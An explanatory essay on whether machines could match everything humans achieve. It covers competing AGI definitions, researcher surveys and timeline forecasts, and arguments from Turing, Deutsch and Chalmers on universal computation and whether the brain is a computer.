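# Could machines match everything humans achieve, and why do some researchers refuse to say when?

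## What would it mean for a machine to match everything humans can achieve?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of research that tries to make machines, nearly always computer programs, do things that people need intelligence to do, such as hold a conversation, prove a theorem, plan a journey or recognise a face. Most of the work has focused on one such ability at a time, but since the 1950s some researchers have wanted a machine with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Such a machine is now usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). People disagree about whether it can exist, whether anyone will build it, and when.

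Whether a machine could match everything humans can achieve, whether anyone will build one, and when are separate questions that are easy to confuse. The possibility claim is that nothing in logic or physics prevents a machine from doing whatever a human can do. The eventuality claim is that someone will build such a machine if work continues and nothing stops it. A timing claim gives a date, a range of dates, or probabilities over dates. Anyone who names a date accepts that the machine will come, and anyone who expects it to come accepts that it can exist. But a person might think AGI is possible and still doubt that it will ever exist, because it would cost too much, say, or because governments will forbid it. A person might also be sure that it is coming and have no idea when.

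John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named the field, held that last position. His *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007), a set of questions and answers for lay readers, states that programmers can make a computer simulate any kind of machine. He described two lines of research, one that imitates human psychology and physiology and one that studies the problems the world presents, and thought that "both should eventually succeed". He declined to give a date, writing that most researchers believed the field still needed new fundamental ideas, so nobody could predict when human-level intelligence would arrive. He thought even the computers of thirty years earlier would have been fast enough if anyone had known how to program them.

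McCarthy treated the board game Go in the same way. Programs played it very badly in 2007, and he expected research to overcome the weakness "sooner or later". In 2016, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind beat the champion Lee Sedol. McCarthy was right, but his remark would not have helped anyone guess the year. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has made the same kind of claim about all human abilities. He told an audience at the University of Toronto that the day will come when "AI will do all the things that we can do", as quoted in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI chief scientist*.

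McCarthy's point about simulation depends on two ideas from the theory of computing. An algorithm, such as long division, is a procedure with steps so exact that someone could follow them without understanding their purpose. A universal computer is a machine that can carry out any algorithm, given the right program and enough time and memory. Alan Turing described such a machine on paper in 1936, and an ordinary laptop is one, apart from its limited memory. So if what the brain does amounts to an algorithm, a universal computer can do it too. The theory of computing does not settle whether the brain works that way.

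### Which humans set the standard

"Everything humans can achieve" is an odd standard because no single person meets it. A good surgeon is rarely a good electrician, and neither is likely to write a great symphony. Judging whether a machine has caught up requires first choosing which people to compare it with, and different choices set very different standards.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, compares the definitions in use. One, from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, is a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Another is a machine that matches a well-educated adult. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides that adult's abilities into ten domains, including reasoning, memory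 and perception, and scores AI systems on each using tests adapted from those psychologists give people. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, scored 57% overall, with very uneven results across the domains. Some forecasting models use a much higher standard, which requires a machine to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning a new skill.

Executives also define AGI in their own ways. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said in 2026 that AGI already existed, but according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026), he meant an AI agent that creates an app briefly worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that he was "70 to 80% there" on AGI, by which he meant a system that would still be uneven but could do almost any intellectual task that people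 do on a computer.

A machine won't necessarily meet these definitions in order, from least to most demanding. A program can outdo the best specialists at one task and fall short of a typical adult at another, so it could satisfy part of a demanding definition while failing a modest one.

### The definitions that forecasters use

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, and use two targets. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point at which machines, without human help, can do every task to a higher standard and at a lower cost than the people who work at it. Full automation of labour (FAOL) is reached when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that unaided machines can do each one better and more cheaply than human workers. For both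 targets, Grace and colleagues told respondents to set aside work in which being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) concerns tasks, while full automation of labor (FAOL) concerns jobs. Grace and colleagues point out that the two should arrive at nearly the same time, since a job consists of tasks, but survey respondents put them more than sixty years apart.

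The instruction about feasibility matters more than it may seem to. Sarma and colleagues separate the moment when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from the moment when people use it widely, and both of those from the moment when it shows in productivity or employment. When American factories electrified, the gains in productivity trailed the first adoption by two to four decades. A computer scientist who names an early year for the capability and an economist who names a late one for its effect on jobs may therefore both be right. The distinction is easy to lose. Sarma and colleagues themselves describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's wording rules out. (Language models drafted most of their text, and RAND's staff revised and checked it.)

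The Forecasting Research Institute puts its questions to a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, measured against human performance in 2025, and cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. A footnote instead describes the standard as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is harder in one respect because the comparison is with the best performer. The panel forecasts whether more than half of its members will agree that AGI exists, so strictly it is predicting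 its own future judgement.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sets the highest bar. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, he defined AGI as a system that can exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can", "and I mean all" (Fortune, 2026). A longer transcript appears in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, a post by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), who persistently criticizes the industry's claims but shares this definition. In it, Hassabis says the system should come up with a breakthrough conjecture, not just solve one. He also wants it to produce a new theory of physics on the scale of Einstein's, and a new genre of art rather than pastiche. He asks for this much because people have done all of these things with human brains.

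A month later, in New Delhi, he proposed training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911, then seeing whether it could arrive by itself at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The Free Press Journal (2026) calls this the Einstein Test. The test is concrete, and it targets originality directly, which exams do not. But a system could pass it and still be very bad at running a meeting. Almost every human would fail it, so a failure would not show that a machine was below the level of an ordinary person. The test would also be hard to run, because present-day systems learn from vast quantities of text, far less survives from before 1911, and the testers would have to keep out every later hint of the answer.

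| Target | Human standard | Physical work | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Human workers, at every task | Counts | Below that of human workers | Grace and colleagues |
| FAOL | Human workers, in every occupation | Counts | Below that of human workers | Grace and colleagues |
| AGI, expert panel | 90th-percentile professional, on at least 90% of non-physical tasks | Does not count | At most five times human labour | Forecasting Research Institute |
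| AGI, Hassabis | The highest human achievements, in every domain | Counts in his Davos version | No condition | Marcus |

The definitions in the table differ most on physical work. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to the FAOL question to think first about truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants, and their list of separate milestones includes folding laundry and installing the wiring in a house. A system could meet the Forecasting Research Institute's bar without being able to pick up a screwdriver. Hassabis's position is less clear. At Davos he added "physical intelligence" to his definition and pointed to the elite athletes walking around the town. In New Delhi, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he said his definition had never changed, but described it as the full range of human cognitive abilities, without mentioning the body. His predicted dates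 have also changed, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

The targets also differ on whether cost matters and whether a single system must do everything. A machine that could do everything a person does, but at ten times the wage, would prove the possibility claim but would not count as HLMI or as the panel's AGI. FAOL requires only that people could build a machine for each occupation, possibly a different one each time, whereas Hassabis and the panel both mean a single system.

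### How to read a forecast

Someone who predicts "AGI in 2040" presumably thinks 2039 and 2041 are possible too. A probability distribution over dates makes this uncertainty explicit by giving the probability that AGI arrives by 2030, by 2040 and so on, perhaps with some probability left for never. Grace and colleagues collected three points on each respondent's distribution. They asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for the probability of the event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They asked the others how likely the event was within fixed periods, usually ten, twenty and fifty years. They then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

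The median forecast is the date by which a forecaster thinks the chance of the event reaches 50%. The forecaster thinks the event is as likely to come after that date, possibly long after, or never, as it is to come before, though people often read the median as the year in which the forecaster expects the event. A group's median is often the date given by its middle member, but Grace and colleagues took theirs from the averaged probability curve.

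A conditional forecast applies only if some assumption holds. The HLMI question assumed that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", which is close to the proviso in the eventuality claim. The FAOL question had no such condition. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures show how much a condition can change a forecast. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without that assumption, the chance by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%, and the chance by 2065 is three quarters of 80%, or 60%, so the unconditional median lies somewhere between those two years. This calculation is rough, because the median answers to different questions may come from different people. Still, quoting 2050 by itself omits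 the 20% chance that the panel reaches no such agreement this century.

### What systems can and cannot do in late 2026

The best systems of late 2026 work at expert level in some fields but still struggle with things that most adults can do. They write sophisticated software and carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. In November, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude and that specialists certified by computer. The hypothesis concerns prime numbers and had been an open problem since 1859. The clearest gap in the systems' abilities is continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. Hassabis told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in January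 that this problem "has not been cracked yet" (Kantrowitz, 2026), and in October Tom's Guide still listed it among the missing capabilities, because a model that meets something new does not automatically update its underlying knowledge. Developers try to compensate by giving systems a store of notes to consult, but lasting memory has proved hard to keep accurate. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, described an experiment in which the facts changed partway through. An agent that simply kept adding to its notes scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. Performance is also inconsistent. Systems that solve hard mathematical problems make elementary slips in logic, and a newer model is not better at everything. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197* (2026), judged OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but in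 many ways less useful, and continued to do most of his work with an older model from Anthropic.

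## Why do many researchers think a machine could do anything a human can?

The usual argument that a machine could match people starts from the brain, not from how well today's systems perform. Ilya Sutskever used it in his 2025 speech at the University of Toronto to explain why he was so sure of his prediction about AI. His one-sentence summary, quoted in Shimabukuro (2025), was that "the brain is a biological computer", so a digital computer should be able to do the same things. He gave no date, and said only that AI would keep getting better "slowly but surely, or maybe not so slowly".

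The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life* remarked that he was leaning on intuition rather than technical detail. That is fair, since one sentence has to leave out most of the steps. Written out in full, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Whatever humans achieve, they achieve with their brains and bodies.
2. Brains and bodies obey the laws of physics.
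3. A computation can reproduce, as accurately as anyone needs, whatever a physical system does under those laws.
4. A universal computer can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory.
5. So a universal computer with the right program, and a body where the task calls for one, could do whatever humans do.

It is hard to accept the four premises and reject the conclusion, so a critic has to reject one of the premises. Alan Turing, the physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher David Chalmers have each defended a version of the argument. Their versions differ mainly on how computation relates to physics, which is also the part of the argument most open to doubt.

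### Brains, bodies and physical law

Deutsch began a 2012 essay on AGI (abridged in Oxford Martin School, 2012) by listing things that no known object except the human brain can do, including understanding why there are infinitely many prime numbers, travelling into space and back unharmed, and cooling something to a billionth of a degree above absolute zero. But brains also needed hands, laboratories, rocket factories and teachers to do the last two. A computer that reproduced only what happens inside the skull would do the thinking but would still need some way to act.

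Turing accepted this limit. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* (Turing, 1951), a radio talk, he told listeners that a digital computer could replace any rival calculating machine but not a bulldozer, a steam engine or a telescope. His argument covers less than Demis Hassabis's Davos definition of AGI, which includes what elite athletes can do. Extending it to physical work means adding sensors and motors. Human bodies show that dexterous machinery of some kind is physically possible, but the theory of computing does not cover how to build it.

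Several critics have argued that intelligence depends on having a body or growing up in a culture. Chalmers answered them in *The Singularity: A Reply*, which responds to 26 commentaries on an earlier paper of his. He wrote that engineers could, if necessary, give the machine a robotic body and surround it with other intelligent systems. They could also simulate the brain's surroundings along with the brain, which would take more computing power but would not change the argument.

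Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argued that every organ of the body appears to be a machine, meaning a complex system of parts that interact according to laws, and he saw no reason to make an exception for the brain. The main alternative is a strong form of dualism, associated with Descartes, in which something nonphysical steers the brain. If nobody could imitate or create that influence, human-level AI might be impossible. Chalmers found little evidence for this form of dualism, though he did not regard the matter as entirely settled. His verdict is more interesting than a committed materialist's would be because he is sympathetic to some kinds of dualism about consciousness.

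A weaker form of dualism holds that consciousness is nonphysical but has no effect on what people do. This view does not undermine the argument, because the conclusion is about behaviour. Chalmers stipulated that intelligence would mean behaviour and the disposition to behave in certain ways. Whether a machine that did everything people do would also understand or feel anything is a separate question.

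### Turing's universal machine

Turing (1950), in *Computing machinery and intelligence*, used a toy example to explain how a single computer can imitate other machines. A wheel with three positions turns to the next position every second unless someone holds it still with a lever, and a lamp lights up in one of the positions. A table with six entries, one for each combination of the three positions and two lever settings, describes the movement completely by giving the wheel's position a second later. One more line records which position lights the lamp.

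A computer that stores this table can work out what the wheel will do and turn its own lamp on and off at the same moments. To imitate another machine, it needs a different table but no new parts. A table for anything as complicated as a brain would be impractically large, but a more compact program can do the same job by working out each entry when it needs it.

Turing used the term "discrete-state machine" for a machine that jumps from one definite state to another. He admitted that, strictly speaking, no such machines exist, since everything moves continuously. A light switch passes through intermediate positions between off and on, but for most purposes people can ignore them. Turing called digital computers universal because one with enough memory and speed can imitate any discrete-state machine, including any other digital computer.

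In a radio talk that the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951, Turing applied universality to the brain. He argued that if any machine deserves to be called a brain, then every digital computer does too, because someone could program the computer to imitate that machine. He also argued that if human brains are machines of a sort, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a human brain.

Turing added that people could reasonably challenge several of his assumptions. For his argument to hold, the brain has to resemble a calculating machine, taking in information and producing answers. Calculation also has to be able to predict the brain's behaviour, at least in principle, and Turing mentioned that the astronomer Arthur Eddington thought quantum mechanics ruled this out. Finally, the computer needs enough speed and storage. Turing thought the machines of 1951 might already be fast enough, but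 he estimated that imitating a brain would take a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer. Any present-day phone has far more storage than that.

The remaining condition was a program, and nobody knew how to write one. Turing compared the problem to writing a treatise about family life on Mars while stranded on a desert island. The writer would not have enough paper, and would not know what to write even with more. Turing agreed with those who objected to calling computers electronic brains, and thought the lack of a known program was their best reason. He was inclined to believe that someone would find the program, but presented this as his own opinion and said there was "plenty of room for others".

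### What a clerk can compute and what nature can do

People often defend the argument by appealing to the Church-Turing thesis, but the thesis in its original form does not imply that a computer can simulate any physical system. Topper (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Possible?*, describes having argued for years that the brain is a physical system, so by "something like the Church-Turing Thesis" a computer must be able to simulate it.

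When Turing began his work, a computer was a person, a clerk who did calculations for a living. Turing imagined a clerk who has as much paper as he wants and follows a book of fixed rules, with "no authority to deviate from them in any detail". He and the American logician Alonzo Church both proposed in 1936, in different terms, that a universal machine can work out anything such a clerk could. This is the Church-Turing thesis. Nobody can prove it, because "anything a clerk could work out by following rules" is not mathematically exact, but every serious attempt to make the phrase exact has produced the same set of solvable problems.

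The thesis concerns clerks, so it leaves open whether a thunderstorm, a liver or a brain does something that no clerk could work out. Some well-defined problems cannot be solved by any clerk. For example, no step-by-step procedure can correctly determine, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever.

Deutsch (1985) pointed out in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* that nothing in logic or mathematics forbids a physical device that can tell whether any given program will stop. A physical theory might predict that a certain device will do this within a fixed time. An ordinary computer could help to test the theory. If the device marked a program as endless, and the program then stopped when someone ran it, the theory would be wrong. If no such device can exist, the laws of physics must rule it out. Similarly, Deutsch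 thought people can build pocket calculators only because the laws of physics happen to allow objects that add and multiply.

The argument therefore depends on a claim about nature, which Deutsch supplied. According to his physical version of the thesis, a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every physical system that can exist in finite form, including anything on which an experiment is possible. A simulation is perfect in his sense if no experiment on inputs and outputs could distinguish it from the real system. If the outcome is partly random, the simulation must produce each possible outcome with the same probability as the real system. The machine must also work "by finite means", which means that each step involves only a finite part of the machine and follows a rule that someone could write down in full.

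Turing's machine falls short of this standard if the world is as physicists described it before quantum theory. In that world, a pendulum's position can take any value in a continuous range. There are more such values than there are finite descriptions to feed into the machine, so the machine can only approximate. Deutsch avoided this problem by describing a universal quantum computer, which he argued could, as far as anyone knew, perfectly simulate every real finite system. The quantum computer can do some tasks faster than Turing's machine, but it cannot compute any function of whole numbers that Turing's machine could not. So if Deutsch's principle is true, no brain is solving problems that are beyond all ordinary computers.

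Deutsch compared the principle to the conservation of energy. No single observation could refute it, but physicists would have to give it up if a theory that contradicted it kept passing its tests. By 2012 he was bolder, writing that AGI "must be possible" because the universality of computation follows from the known laws of physics. In the LessWrong thread *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, readers discussing the unabridged essay quote him as saying that he proved this in the 1980s. But in his 1985 paper he argued only that quantum theory is compatible with the principle, and he acknowledged that his quantum computer could simulate some idealised systems, those completely cut off from their surroundings at zero temperature, as closely as anyone likes but not perfectly.

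*Computable functions, quantum measurements, and quantum dynamics* describes operations that obey the general mathematical rules of quantum theory but would contradict the Church-Turing thesis if anyone could carry them out. Either nature does not allow those operations or the thesis needs revising. Deutsch's reasoning applies to quantum computers, which change only a small part of themselves at each step, but the general rules of quantum theory allow more than that. Physicists also have no agreed theory that combines quantum mechanics with gravity, so nobody can yet check the principle against the complete laws of nature.

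The argument about machines can still hold despite these objections, because it doesn't require computers to simulate everything in nature. They only need to reproduce the processes in brains and bodies that affect behaviour. Perhaps no computer can simulate an evaporating black hole, but that would have no obvious bearing on whether one can write a sonnet. This narrower claim depends much less on assumptions about physics but more on biology, since we need to know which processes in the brain matter. Sutskever skipped this question when he simply called the brain a computer.

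The physicist Roger Penrose thinks even the narrower claim is false, because he believes the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Chalmers replied that such processes would still be part of nature, so engineers might learn to build something that uses them. The possibility claim covers any machine, not only digital computers. He gave a similar answer to Selmer Bringsjord, who holds that human minds are more powerful than any Turing machine. Chalmers suggested that an ordinary computer connected to the right laboratory equipment could assemble a machine that was not an ordinary computer.

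This seems a good reply, but if the brain does something no algorithm can, there is no longer any guarantee that the kind of computer people already know how to build would be enough. The more closely the machine has to copy living tissue, the less interesting it is that such a machine is possible, since biological reproduction is already, as Chalmers himself puts it, the "currently standard method of creating human-level intelligence".

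### How exact the copy has to be

A digital computer stores each number to a limited number of digits, whereas many quantities in the brain seem to vary continuously. Turing raised this objection to his own view in 1950, writing that a small error about the size of the impulse reaching a nerve cell may make a large difference to the impulse leaving it. Such errors can grow, as they do in weather forecasts, until the simulated brain does something the real one would not have done. This might make it impossible to predict what a particular person will say next week.

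But a machine can match human abilities without predicting what a particular person will do. Turing's 1950 paper gives the example of a differential analyser, a machine that calculates with continuously varying quantities and so gives slightly inexact answers. A digital computer could not predict exactly what value the analyser would give for pi, but it could pick at random from likely answers such as 3.13, 3.14 and 3.15, favouring the likelier ones. A questioner would then find it hard to tell the two machines apart. Deutsch's definition of perfect simulation likewise requires the right probabilities. If chance events in the brain affect what people say, even an exact physical duplicate of a person would not always say the same thing as the original.

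Randomness is not a great obstacle in itself. Turing suggested in his broadcast that a computer could get randomness from something like a roulette wheel or a lump of radium. He added that this was not really necessary, because it is easy to design a machine whose behaviour looks random to anyone who does not know how it works.

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) responds to Landgrebe and Smith, who argue that AGI would require a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour, and that no such model can exist because the brain is too complex a system. Rapaport replies that there is no generic brain for the model to predict. People differ widely in what they can do, and an AGI only has to come within the human range. People also get by on inexact predictions, so it seems odd to demand exact ones of a machine. He thinks Landgrebe and Smith have shown,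 at most, that the task is impossible in practice with current mathematics.

It is still unclear how accurate a brain simulation would need to be. A rough model might manage small talk but lack whatever allows a few people to do outstanding work. To match everything humans can achieve, the model would have to be accurate enough to do that work too.

More detailed simulations also need more computing power, which worried Topper after reading the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. A soap bubble settles into the shape with the smallest surface without calculating anything, while a computer needs a lot of computation to find the same shape. If the brain produces intelligence the way a bubble produces its shape, a computer could still simulate the brain's physics, but if it had to do so atom by atom, it would need far more computing power than is realistic. Topper found this disturbing for a while, then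 decided that the argument fails because it rests on a confused idea of what computation is.

He may be right about that, but the argument still depends heavily on the phrase "given enough time and memory." If the smallest adequate program needed more memory than all the matter in the universe could provide, physics would prevent a digital computer from matching people. Brains show that intelligence fits inside a skull, but not that a digital computer can produce it with anywhere near as few resources. Most researchers who accept the argument assume that a program can leave out nearly all of the brain's physical detail and still do what the brain does.

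### Copying a brain, describing intelligence, or neither

Chalmers's version of the argument is about what people will be able to do, rather than what is possible "in principle". He reasoned that the human brain is a machine and that people will have the capacity to emulate it before long. If they do emulate it, there will be AI. So, "absent defeaters", there will be AI before long. By "emulate" he meant simulating the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. He defined AI as a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which requires much less than matching everything humans can achieve. But if emulation works for an average brain, it ought to work for an exceptional one too, and for a whole laboratory of brains that talk to one another.

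Brain emulation is attractive because nobody would have to understand intelligence first. Chalmers thought that researchers might copy a brain by brute force before they understood how it works, and that they could then learn how it works by experimenting on the copy.

In 1955, AI founders John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked for money to hold a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They based their proposal on the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence, including learning, so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They offered this as a starting point for research and did not try to derive it from physics.

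Emulating a brain could work even if the Dartmouth programme, read as a search for compact principles of intelligence, failed. Someone might have a complete description of every cell in a brain and still not know how it comes up with a joke. The search would fail if intelligence turned out to have no precise description much shorter than a description of the brain itself, but that wouldn't rule out emulation.

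A machine might also learn its abilities, without anyone copying a brain or spelling out what intelligence is. Turing expected this, and told his radio audience that programming a machine to think would be a lot like teaching. The programmer would not need to understand how the instructions led to the behaviour, any more than a gardener needs to understand germination. Chalmers lists machine learning among the possible routes, along with artificial evolution, in which programs vary and the better ones survive. He doubts that anyone will succeed by writing the whole program by hand. Deutsch, by contrast, argued in a 2012 essay that nobody can build an AGI without first understanding how people create new explanations, which he regards as a problem for philosophy rather than for computer science or neuroscience.

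Chalmers also argued from evolution. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out a problem with this argument in their commentary on his paper. Intelligence may be so hard to evolve that it appears on only a tiny number of planets, but the inhabitants of any such planet would still find that evolution had succeeded on theirs. Human existence is therefore weak evidence that evolving intelligence is easy. Finding that intelligence had evolved more than once on Earth would strengthen the argument, and octopuses are a candidate. In his reply, Chalmers accepted that doubts like these were serious enough to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role and rest his case mainly on emulation.

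### From possible to eventual

The summary of a talk by Deutsch, in Deutsch and Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, describes AGI as "inevitable but very hard", with no sign that it is imminent. The universality of computation might justify calling AGI possible, but calling it inevitable requires further assumptions about what people will want, what they can afford and how long they will survive.

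Chalmers assumed, in a footnote, that people will do something if they have the capacity, enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. A defeater is anything that stops them from using a capacity they have. Some defeaters affect motivation, as people may lose interest, or decide that AI would be bad and prevent the research. Others are circumstances, such as a nuclear war that sets technology back a long way.

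Chalmers concludes that AI will come "absent defeaters", and his published definition of a defeater does not cover every possible obstacle. If the brain turned out to be impossible to emulate, that would not be a defeater but a sign that people never had the capacity to build AI, and his argument would be wrong. A 2009 post on the blog Rationally Speaking, whose author had heard Chalmers present the argument, took the phrase to mean absent anything that might get in the way. That reading makes the conclusion trivial, because anything will happen unless something prevents it.

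Even so, the philosopher Jesse Prinz was right to insist that the qualification matters. Prinz (2013) pointed out that the likelihood of the outcome depends on the likelihood of the defeaters, and Chalmers's argument includes no estimate of how likely they are. Chalmers agreed that considerations internal to AI could not settle this.

The eventuality claim depends on four conditions of this kind: people keep trying, they can afford to succeed, no catastrophe stops them for good, and no ban does either. Cost is the hardest to classify. Chalmers noted that a shortage of resources might count as an unfavourable circumstance, or might mean that the capacity was never there. If a brain emulation would cost more than the whole world produces, nobody will build it, whichever label we use. Prices could fall enough to change that, but the theory of computing doesn't guarantee that they will.

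Work on AGI could also stop without any disaster. Companies might find that cheap systems that do most jobs well earn nearly all the money, so they might never pay to develop the last few human abilities. This would be a motivational defeater in Chalmers's sense, even if nobody opposed AGI.

Whether a war or a ban could prove a prediction of AGI wrong depends on whether the prediction has a deadline. If the claim is only that AGI will arrive eventually, a fifty-year ban would be a delay, as would a war from which civilisation recovers in two hundred years. Only something permanent would make the claim false, so a ban would have to hold everywhere, through every change of government, for as long as people were able to build the machine. If the claim is that AGI will arrive within a few centuries, a long enough delay would also make it false.

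Even with unlimited time, AGI might never be built, because something could permanently end the attempt first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each century brings a 20% chance that somebody builds AGI and a 5% chance that the attempt ends for good, and that otherwise the next century begins with the same odds. One of the two events will almost certainly happen eventually, and the chance that AGI comes first is 20 ÷ (20 + 5), or 80%. The chance would be lower if the odds of success shrank from century to century, as they might if the easy ideas ran out.

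Chalmers defined "before long" as within centuries, to be conservative. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. When a critic objected that the brain might be too complex to emulate in time, Chalmers sketched a possible schedule. He thought researchers would probably be able to simulate individual cells and their changing connections very well by the end of this century. He allowed another century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall layout, and a third for the body and its surroundings, which takes the schedule to about 2300. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates" and said they were not science.

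## Is the brain a computer?

People who call the brain a computer can mean very different things, but almost nobody means that it works like a laptop. A laptop's processor fetches instructions from a separate memory and runs whatever program the owner installs. In a brain, billions of cells work at once, the same tissue stores memories and does the thinking, and there is no way to install a program.

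A more serious claim, known as the computational view of the brain, is that the brain produces intelligent behaviour by transforming information according to rules, in ways a computer could reproduce. For example, when a twig snaps to your left, the sound reaches your left ear slightly before your right, and your brain uses the delay to work out the direction. On this view, the important part is the rule that links delays to directions, which neurons carry out in people but something else could carry out too.

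The most modest claim is that a computer could simulate the brain, as it can simulate the weather. This would not show that the brain itself computes, since forecasting programs can calculate how air, heat and moisture will move even though a storm isn't computing anything.

The argument from universal computation depends only on this weakest claim. It would hold even if the brain computed no more than a storm does. The computational view matters because it suggests an easier way to reproduce what the brain does. A programmer could reproduce what a pocket calculator does by simulating every electron in its chip, but it would be far easier to write a program that multiplies. If the brain also follows rules that don't depend on its biology, programmers can copy those rules without simulating the biology. If it doesn't, they may have to simulate a great deal of tissue or find another way to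 get the same behaviour.

### From logical neurons to physical computation

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described a neuron as a kind of switch. At each tick of a clock it either fires or stays silent, depending on which of its inputs fired just before. A neuron with two inputs computes "A and B" if it fires only when both inputs have fired, and "A or B" if either is enough. An input that prevents firing supplies "not". Any logical statement built from "and", "or" and "not" therefore corresponds to some network of these neurons.

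Real neurons are much messier, but the paper showed how cells with no understanding of logic could together carry out logical operations. Artificial neural networks, the basis of most AI today, descend from the same idea.

The neuroscientist David Marr gave the computational view its best-known form in his book *Vision* (1982). He thought a full explanation of an information-processing system has three levels, and he used a cash register as an example. The top level is what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds prices because addition gives the right bill. The middle level is the procedure, such as adding the last digits first and carrying the one. The bottom level is the hardware, which could be gears or a chip. Different procedures can produce the same sum, and the same procedure can run on different hardware, so an engineer who knew the brain's top two levels could in principle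 ignore the third.

Marr's scheme includes no test for which physical systems compute. If following a describable rule were enough, planets and stomachs would both qualify. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini has proposed a stricter test. A physical system computes if it is a mechanism whose function is to transform its states according to a rule, and if the rule would work just as well on some other material. Addition meets this test because it can be done with beads, voltages or ink marks, but digestion doesn't, because a stomach has to work on food. Piccinini thinks the brain computes too, since what matters about the signals between neurons is largely their rate and timing. He thinks its computation is neither quite digital nor quite analogue.

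### A fact, a metaphor or a matter of words

In *Brains as Computers*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette (2022) argued that a computer is a programmable thing and that a brain is not one, at least not literally. He was answering Richards and Lillicrap, two researchers who regard the debate as semantic. They define a computer as physical machinery that can in theory carry out any algorithm. People can do this if, like Turing's clerk, they have enough paper.

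Brette replied that the phrase "can in theory" hides the difficulty. Someone could in theory assemble a large enough pile of electronic components into a circuit for any function, but the pile is not a computer, because it lacks machinery that builds the right circuit when a user gives it instructions. So he asks who instructs the brain. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield believed that a separate mind programs it, but most neuroscientists don't believe in such a mind. Evolution doesn't write programs either, because it works by selecting among random changes. Brette adds that a cat can't program itself to play chess.

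He does accept that an educated person doing long multiplication is a computer in the original sense of the word, and he thinks this is why the comparison is so appealing. Engineers modelled computers on people doing sums and borrowed words such as "memory" from human psychology. Neuroscientists then borrowed the words back to explain the mind.

Whether the brain is a computer depends largely on definitions. It is one under Richards and Lillicrap's definition, but not under a definition that requires a user and a program. *The brain-computer analogy*, a review of twelve articles on the question, found that every author treated the meaning of the words as a crucial concern.

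But part of the dispute is about brains rather than words. An algorithm works in steps, and Brette points out that many things that follow physical laws don't. Planets obey laws of motion without carrying out steps. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations from 1952, describes the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane. A computer solves the equations in small steps, but the membrane takes no such steps. Brette's *What is computational neuroscience?* compares a row of dominoes with a tent. Physics describes how each responds to a push, but only the dominoes' response resembles an algorithm.

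If the brain is more like the tent, a computer can still simulate it. Brette himself says that an algorithm can simulate the Hodgkin-Huxley model, so most of his case doesn't challenge the argument from physics, although he also doubts that algorithms can capture all behaviour. His case does challenge the less demanding route, which is to copy the brain's procedure without simulating its cells. Engineers deliberately keep a computer's physics from interfering with its program, and evolution had no reason to do the same. Brette (2026) still holds, in *Brains beyond computers*, that computation is a poor concept for biology because nobody engineered living things. If Brette is right, Marr's levels may be too intertwined in the brain for anyone to separate the procedure from the cells.

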